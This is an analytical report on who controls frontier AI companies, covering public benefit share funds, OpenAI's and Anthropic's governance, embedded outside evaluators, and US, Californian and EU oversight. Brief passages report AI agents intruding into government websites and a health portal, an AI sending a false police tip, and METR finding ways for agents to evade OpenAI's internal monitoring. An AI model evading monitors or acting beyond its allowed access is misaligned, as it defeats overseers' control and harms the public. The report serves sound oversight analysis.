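On 18 October, a month before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may contribute another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people, and Anthropic gives AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem it could address. The fund may not use any of its shares for lobbying or political donations. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic said that pledges by its founders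 and employees bring the total to roughly 20% of its shares.

Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it controls the shares until the fund sells them or gives them away. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law generally bars a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so the fund probably can't vote its shares for now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company had not yet disclosed the baseline or who would oversee the fund, but promised more details in the coming months. The fund is a limited liability company, which has to disclose less than a charitable foundation. Anthropic says it chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf warns that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.

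Musk urged Anthropic to give shares directly to the public. The day after Anthropic's announcement, he promised every American child a share in SpaceX, his rocket company, which also develops AI. *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026) valued this pledge at about $10.8 billion, or 1% of his SpaceX holdings. In November he doubled the offer to two shares per child. *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) put the new total at about $18 billion. That would be around $250 for each of roughly 73 million children.

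The pledge would not reach "every kid", because the shares go only to active Trump Accounts, which are tax-advantaged investment accounts for children (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*). SpaceX would give one of the two shares and Musk the other. SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, which slightly reduces every existing investor's stake (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*). Musk can't give his half until June 2027, when a temporary ban on selling his shares ends.

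| Offer | Who would own the shares | Who would vote them | Could the giver withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's | US government, through a fund | Undecided | Yes, until OpenAI hands them over |
| Anthropic's | A subsidiary of Anthropic | Probably nobody, while Anthropic owns the fund | It can decline to add more, and it controls the fund |
| Musk's | Children with Trump Accounts | Unclear | Not after delivery, but future gifts depend on his word |

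Musk's offer transfers ownership most completely, but the children would still have almost no influence over SpaceX. If one share per child is 1% of his holdings, two shares per child are 2%. Even if all shares had equal votes and all the children's shares were voted the same way, Musk would outvote them by about 50 to 1.

### What 5% would pay

VandeHei and Allen use a hypothetical valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic, which would make a 5% stake worth $100 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year would provide $4 billion, or about $12 for each of 340 million Americans. Alaska's fund releases nearly as much each year for a state of about 740,000 people.

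The table shows what AI companies would have to be worth in total to support larger payments at the same 4% rate.

| Yearly payment per American | Fund needed | Value needed with 5% stakes | With 20% stakes | With 50% stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $0.1 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| $100 | $0.85 trillion | $17 trillion | $4.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| $1,000 | $8.5 trillion | $170 trillion | $43 trillion | $17 trillion |
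| $12,000 | $102 trillion | $2,040 trillion | $510 trillion | $204 trillion |

A fund with 5% stakes in AI companies could match Alaska's 2025 dividend only if those companies were worth more than all the world's listed companies were that year. Even a fund that owned half of every company probably could not pay each person $1,000 a month, which would still be a low income, unless AI made the whole economy many times larger. A fund could pay each recipient more if it paid fewer people. If the $4 billion went only to a million workers who had lost their jobs to AI, each would receive $4,000.

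Anthropic's formula would raise its fund's stake as the company grew. If the company's value tripled from a baseline of $2 trillion, the stake could reach 13% with each 50% step measured from the original baseline, but only 9% with each step measured from the last. A 4% payout would come to about $92 or $64 per American, respectively. Both amounts are much larger than $12, but they depend on the board choosing to add shares at each step.

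Taxes could raise similar amounts without any gift. A $2 trillion company valued at 25 times its profits earns $80 billion a year. Raising its tax rate by five percentage points would bring in $4 billion a year, the same as the 4% payout from a 5% stake. Shares have an advantage while a company is growing fast, because their value can rise long before the company makes a taxable profit. But a tax doesn't need the company's consent, and the company can't decide who receives the money.

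### When the regulator is also a shareholder

The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, opposes government stakes in AI companies, calling them "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026). One serious objection is the conflict between regulating a company and profiting from it, which Abdullahi (2026) also raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety order halved the value of a $2 trillion company, a government with a 5% stake would lose $50 billion. It might also favour that company over competitors it held no shares in.

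Supporters could reply that governments already profit from the companies they regulate. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, the company in the tax example would owe nearly $17 billion a year, about four times what the stake would pay. This is a good reply for small stakes, but the conflict of interest grows with the stake. A fund large enough to matter to households would give politicians a reason to protect the value of its shares. If AI shares paid every American $1,000 a year, a rule that halved their value would eventually cost each voter $500 a year, and many voters would probably oppose it.

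Another reply is to diversify the investments. OpenAI proposed in April that a Public Wealth Fund should hold a range of assets, including businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. Ordinary AI regulation would then cost the fund less, but the public would also gain less if a few developers captured most of the profits.

Even a diversified fund can have this problem, as Norway's does. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's rules for dropping companies on ethical grounds. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their business with Israel. The fund held only a small part of each company, but its shares in the three together made up a large part of its portfolio.

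The government could also give up its votes or leave them to an independent manager. When the United States took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. That limits political interference in the company, but officials still gain if its shares rise. The manager's independence would be hard to guarantee, because the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals would probably let a president replace the heads of a new federal fund.

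Giving up votes also means the public gets income but no say in decisions. Income and control are easy to separate. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share with no claim on profits gives the founders 50.1% of general shareholder votes. A government could likewise ask for a veto over a few decisions instead of a percentage of the company. The United States did this in June 2025, when it took a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it block the company from closing plants or moving jobs abroad. But President Trump exercises those powers personally while he is in office. A golden share in an AI company would be a stronger check than 5% of its stock, but on the same terms it would mostly transfer power to the president.

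## How AI companies' own governance structures have worked

A government that wants a veto over an AI company's decisions may find that the company has already promised one to another body. A foundation controls OpenAI, a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and Meta funds an Oversight Board that rules on posts. These structures are still experiments. A useful test of each is whether it has ever stopped something that both the company's leaders and its investors wanted, because a structure that only settles disputes between those two groups doesn't protect anyone else.

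### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control, with a duty to the charity's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

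OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but little leverage. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company surviving. If they had left, the board would have controlled an organisation with almost no staff.

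The episode is weaker evidence about safety than it first appears. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety, and the directors never gave staff a detailed explanation. Employees might have behaved differently if the board had been blocking a model that had just failed a test for dangerous weapons capabilities.

The employee revolt was the kind of check on power that AI could weaken. If AI did most of OpenAI's research, a future board or chief executive could ignore a walkout.

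### What the foundation and the attorneys general can do

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the nonprofit focused on charitable work. Investors wanted a change because the old structure capped their returns. But OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware, and the attorneys general of both states can act if a charity gives away its assets improperly. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

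This is the clearest case of anyone stopping a plan that an AI company's leaders and investors both wanted, and elected officials outside the company did it. They succeeded only in part, since investors still got the cap on their returns removed.

OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025. According to Stokel-Walker, the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the new corporation, and a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that it can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

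But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they would often be overruling themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the public better than the earlier proposals did, but worries that these directors will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware made OpenAI agree to have at least two foundation directors without seats on the corporation's board. These include the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, though Christiano attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

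The committee also has to intervene to stop a release once someone else has approved it. An internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. There is no well-known case of the committee halting a release. It may never have needed to, it may work by quiet persuasion, or it may be reluctant to act.

The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, and the president can't dismiss them. But they have few AI specialists and depend on OpenAI for much of their information about the company. They could also agree to weaker terms. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because its structure kept it from getting a good price for its shares.

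A private lawsuit has not added another check on OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded the organization and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity's purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The restructuring stood, and the court did not decide whether the leaders had betrayed that purpose.

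### How Anthropic divides its votes

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has tried to build a check into its share structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect most of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as independent, with no financial interest in the company, and says they are meant to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders.

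In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Just before the sale it created another special share, which gives its seven co-founders a majority of votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock. The table combines that statement with three accounts of the filings: *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

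| Who (class of share) | Whom they appoint | What they can block | Can they amend or dissolve the trust's powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees (T) | Four of seven directors, and new trustees | Nothing by shareholder vote; board decisions, if their directors agree | Not alone |
| Co-founders' company (F) | Three of seven directors | Any general shareholder resolution | They can overrule the trust if employees agree |
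| Employees other than co-founders (E) | Nobody | A few limited matters | They can overrule the trust if the co-founders agree |
| Public shareholders (A) | Nobody, unless the co-founders are deadlocked | Nothing, unless the co-founders are deadlocked | Not alone |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (N) | Nobody | Only what the law lets them vote on | Not alone |

The co-founders' share keeps its 50.1% of general votes no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells. If no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three co-founders as members for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

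Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still a majority of the general votes.

Outside investors lost influence in the sale. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that investors with preferred shares previously elected one director, and holders of common shares elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Now one general vote fills all three seats, and the co-founders win it whenever they agree. Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google holds 13.4%, but neither has an ordinary vote.

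These partners have no votes, but they do have leverage because they also supply Anthropic with computing power. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the year from September 2026. That is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. The share sale raised about $117 billion, so Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model for a few months. A long pause would be harder to afford, and suppliers have contractual rights if the company stops paying. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

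### Whether the trust could overrule the founders

The trust exercises almost all of its power by choosing directors. Popular AI points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to stop the release, or replace them with people who would. It isn't clear that such a decision would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that it do so.

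In practice, directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have rarely been a majority of the company's board. The trust's fourth director took his seat in April 2026, but another, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trust still hadn't replaced him in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. If the two groups had disagreed, the trust's directors would have lost, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat. Zinner notes that one of the trust's seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees may not always be able to fill all four on their own.

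Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must first notify the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would ordinarily require independent directors on the committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board seats. The notice gives management a chance to lobby against a trustee it doesn't want, though not the power to veto one.

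Outsiders have struggled to tell how strong Anthropic's trust is because its rules were secret. In October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. loops found that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and thought the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The share sale forced Anthropic to disclose more, including how trustees are chosen and what rights each class of stock carries.

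The most important secret terms concerned who could override the trust. The trust's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise as the trust gained seats. They called this a failsafe for an untested design. The online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that, without knowing the exact thresholds, nobody could rule out that a few big investors could abolish the trust whenever they disagreed with it.

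Mowshowitz concludes from the new filing that the co-founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. This makes financial investors much less likely to overrule it, which is an improvement if they were the main threat. But it also means that the co-founders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, can remove it if employees agree. Employees own shares too, and the only time the staff of a leading AI company had to choose between their chief executive and a board with a public mission, nearly all of them chose the chief executive.

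The trust doesn't appear to have stopped anything that Anthropic's leaders and investors wanted. This isn't strong evidence against it, because it has had the right to elect a majority of the board only since February 2026, and any disagreements could have been settled privately. But the co-founders gained their extra votes while the trust was in place. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve them. It isn't public whether the trustees welcomed, resisted or bargained over the change.

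### Protecting the mission from shareholders

Defenders of these structures usually argue that ordinary shareholders would push a company to put profit first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, in his view they would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing his offer, because it was far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused it after weighing the effect on the public.

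Protection from hostile takeovers is an advantage for an AI company, since a buyer could otherwise acquire its models along with its shares. It could also help the company delay a product. Anthropic's directors can defend a costly safety measure in court by pointing to the company's stated purpose, and its co-founders can't lose a shareholder vote over the measure.

But the law permits such choices without requiring them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for failing to balance the competing interests; the people the company is supposed to benefit can't. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The few other listed public benefit corporations, which include an eyewear maker and an insurer, are far smaller, so they offer little guidance.

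Insulating a company from shareholders also concentrates power in the people who still control it. At Anthropic, these are seven unelected co-founders and a handful of trustees who pick their own successors. Frazier calls the selection of the trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In Rost's terms, the arrangement does badly on accountability, because the trustees don't have to justify themselves to anyone who could dismiss them on the public's behalf. It also does badly on non-domination, because everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

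The co-founders also have a financial interest. At the closing price on 20 November, each one's ordinary shares were worth about $21 billion, or $4 billion after the promised donations. The trustees don't have this conflict of interest, so they are better placed to judge a choice between safety and growth, but they may not have the right expertise. Between them, the four in office at the time of the sale ran a health charity and a national security think tank, chaired the Federal Reserve, and taught physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That mix may suit questions about power, as opposed to technical safety, better than he suggests.

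The defence therefore holds for hostile buyers and impatient funds, but it doesn't cover the case where founders and investors agree. They might well agree at an AI company racing to automate its own research, because a bigger lead would serve both the founders' mission, as they see it, and the investors' returns. A stronger design would give people outside the company some say over who becomes a trustee and bar the co-founders from voting on any proposal to weaken the trust.

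### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the longest record of any of these bodies. It began hearing cases in October 2020, when the company was still called Facebook, and its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta pays for it through a trust whose money the company can't take back. The Board decides whether particular posts should stay up, and Meta has to comply unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta has to answer in public, usually within 60 days, but doesn't have to adopt.

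In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up because it considered the video newsworthy. That June, Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding order to remove the video and a nonbinding recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta took down the video but declined to suspend him.

By the Oversight Board's own count, Meta had carried out or started on about three-quarters of the Board's more than 300 recommendations by late 2025. That is a high rate for advice, but the count weights every recommendation equally. Telling users which rule they have broken, which costs Meta little, counts as much as a change that would reduce its advertising income.

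The Board has occasionally resisted Meta's leaders on something they cared about. After Meta suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, the Board upheld the suspension but ruled that Meta couldn't leave its length open, so the company set a term of two years. In January 2025, Meta ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the Board. In April, the Board complained that Meta had acted hastily, but it had no power to reverse the changes.

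The Board has stopped decisions about individual posts but none about the business. An AI company could copy it by, for instance, letting outsiders rule on users whose accounts it had closed, which would give people a fairer hearing without limiting what the company builds or whom it sells to. The deadline for a public answer would be more useful to copy, because it would make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a safety recommendation.

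### Outside assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

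OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An earlier exercise suggests what such access can achieve. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error when the exercise began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The outside researchers had found a serious gap, but OpenAI had its own reasons to close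 it.

Anthropic compares the METR staff working inside the company to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR can only publish what it finds, and it is there because Anthropic invited it. Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, which gives the assessors some protection, but a company with a large enough lead might accept the embarrassment. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting embedded evaluators but treating any slowdown as something the whole industry would have to do together.

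Redaction could also hide the facts that matter most for power. If METR's staff learned that AI had made a company's research five times as fast, regulators and rival governments would badly want to know, but the company could plausibly call it a trade secret. METR now has people inside two of the leading companies, so it may be better placed than any public body to notice one getting far ahead of the other. It would need the right to compare its findings from each and to warn a government privately when it can't publish them.

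## National oversight of AI in practice

Outside assessors can work inside an AI company only as long as the company allows it, but a government can legally compel the company to act. In June 2026, the United States used this power to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models within days. The officials involved followed no published rules, and it is unclear who could have overruled them.

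### The June order and the forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

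The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no mandatory licence. It also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that could do most office jobs but was poor at hacking wouldn't meet it.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, its publicly available version. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the government apparently imposed the controls because Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, reported a way around the model's safeguards. It criticises the government for acting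 without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and only after customers had started to rely on the model.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

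### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system. His *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) covers open questions about how the system works, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center, makes the case for the label. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early, and in practice decides when the public can have it. None of these steps is a licence, but together they have the same effect. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

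OpenAI's planned open launch broke no law, and the company could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is a good example of what Pettit means by domination, since a power to interfere at will can change how a company behaves even when no one uses it.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully create a mandatory permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That is probably right about a formal permit system. Export controls, however, rest on a 2018 law that shields decisions made under it from most of the court review that other agencies' decisions face. A company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional or went beyond the law, but few companies could delay a product for as long as the case would take. The informal system may therefore be harder to challenge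 than a formal one would have been.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

This secrecy makes abuse easier. In one of Conner's hypothetical cases, the president names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democrats. In another, he holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. The first would be a mild version of the "exclusive access" route to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, and people outside the government might not know about it.

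The Defense Department has also been fighting Anthropic since February and has tried to designate it a "supply chain risk", so outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision was made for safety or out of a grudge. Adam Thierer, a libertarian analyst quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the priority had become "taking down Anthropic" and worried about what this meant for other companies out of political favour.

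There is a reasonable case for some discretion, because a dangerous model may need to be stopped within hours, and publishing the exact threshold could help a company train a model to score just below it. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This seems better than giving the president unlimited power or none, because a judge can review an order a week later without delaying it.

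The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Joseph Hoefer, a consultant quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. In practice, the government's informal power applies mainly to American companies that keep their models on their own servers.

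### From a moral accord to a demand

On 29 September, Trump and about 20 executives and investors signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. Its main recommendations, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), are that companies have internal controls during training, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg said this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports, and the accord provides for no sanctions.

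The executives signed just after OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. In August OpenAI also learned that an agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Incidents like these have to be detected and reported before a board can audit them or a government can respond.

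In October the White House took a harder line after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police and misused government websites. According to VandeHei and Allen, the administration said that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". No general federal statute requires such reports, which is one reason members of Congress have proposed one. After June, companies will probably comply anyway. But such a demand can change from week to week, and it gives the public no right to see the reports.

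### The federal testing centre

The US Commerce Department has a body that tests frontier models, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until it was recently renamed. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

By Kornbluh's figures, the FDA spends about 210 times as much on overseeing drugs as the centre's whole budget. The gap in legal powers matters more:

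| | FDA, for drugs | Federal testing centre, for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can it demand evidence? | Yes, before approval | No, companies choose what to share |
| Can it inspect? | Yes, including factories | Only by agreement |
| Can it keep a product off the market? | Yes | No |
| What if it is too busy to finish? | The drug waits | The model can go on sale |

More money would let the centre test more models, but the centre still couldn't make a company hand one over. Its influence comes from being part of the Commerce Department, which applies export controls and could respond to a worrying test result with an order like the one in June. That gives companies a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to hide bad news. The department also promotes American exports, so the centre has the same conflict between promoting an industry and overseeing it that Congress tried to remove from nuclear regulation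 in 1974.

The James Madison Institute opposes giving the government firmer powers, and argues that any "regulatory choke point" would become a political tool for later administrations. The events of June weaken this as an argument against legislation, because the choke point already exists and a statute could at least define when a president may use it.

### California's laws and its plan

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state, so California can bind much of the industry without waiting for Congress. Its main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or face civil penalties. They must also summarise for the state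 the risks from using their models internally, which makes SB 53 one of very few laws to cover a model that a company never sells.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. This approach produces evidence for later rules, but a company with a weak plan can comply by publishing and following it. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also trivial for a company of Google's size.

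In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that check AI for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. He then asked a group of experts for something stronger. Their plan, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), came out on 18 November. It recommends that:

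- the state, rather than companies, set minimum safety standards
- independent testers check models during training, development and deployment
- companies show that they can shut a model down, and the state be able to order this in an emergency
- the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

Kornbluh adds that state-licensed auditors would continuously oversee the largest developers. This would give outside assessors the legal basis that METR's staff at Anthropic lack.

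The cap is the only part of the plan aimed at the process that could give one company a runaway lead, although the experts justify it on safety grounds. Its effect would depend on the wording. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI described it as a ban, whereas the governor's office describes it as a power that officials could use. A ban would be harder for a company to bargain away, but officials could adapt their use of a power as the evidence changes. However, a governor might use that power against a company he disliked, just as a president might use export controls. A governor might misuse shutdown orders in the same way, so the law should define an emergency and let a court review each order quickly.

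None of this plan is law yet. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to pursue legislation when he takes office in January, and on 7 December legislators introduced two bills to carry out the plan. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that AB 1 would extend the current rules to more companies and to the development of models as well as their release. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ training operations. A lower threshold would help as better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing.

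The second bill, SB 27, goes much further. It would limit the share of a company's computing that goes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models for building their successors. The state would decide how the limits changed over time. Mowshowitz supports both bills, though he says he wouldn't have backed anything like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared the state would implement it badly. Slowing Californian companies could shift power to developers in other countries.

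### Proposals in Congress

Congress hasn't passed any of the main federal proposals. The table lists these proposals, most of which Kornbluh describes, and the measures that already apply.

| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary early access for the government | In force, but the president can revoke it |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Law |
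| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Certified testers and registered auditors | Law |
| California AB 1 and SB 27 | Auditors inside companies; limits on automated AI research | Introduced on 7 December |
| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Testers assigned by the government, incident reports and liability for harm | Proposed in Congress |
| Lieu and Moran | A working off switch for the most powerful models | Proposed in Congress |
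| Kelly | Official hazard levels, with required safeguards, within six months | Proposed in Congress |
| Casar and Sanders | A ban on recursive self-improvement | Proposed in Congress |

The Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy bill would fix two recurring problems. The government would assign the testers, so a company couldn't pick a friendly one. The testers would check a model before broad internal use as well as before release, so a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model to itself. The bill also leaves states free to set stricter rules. It has sponsors from both parties, but if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again in the new Congress.

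### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a statute that specifies who can demand what from an AI company. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

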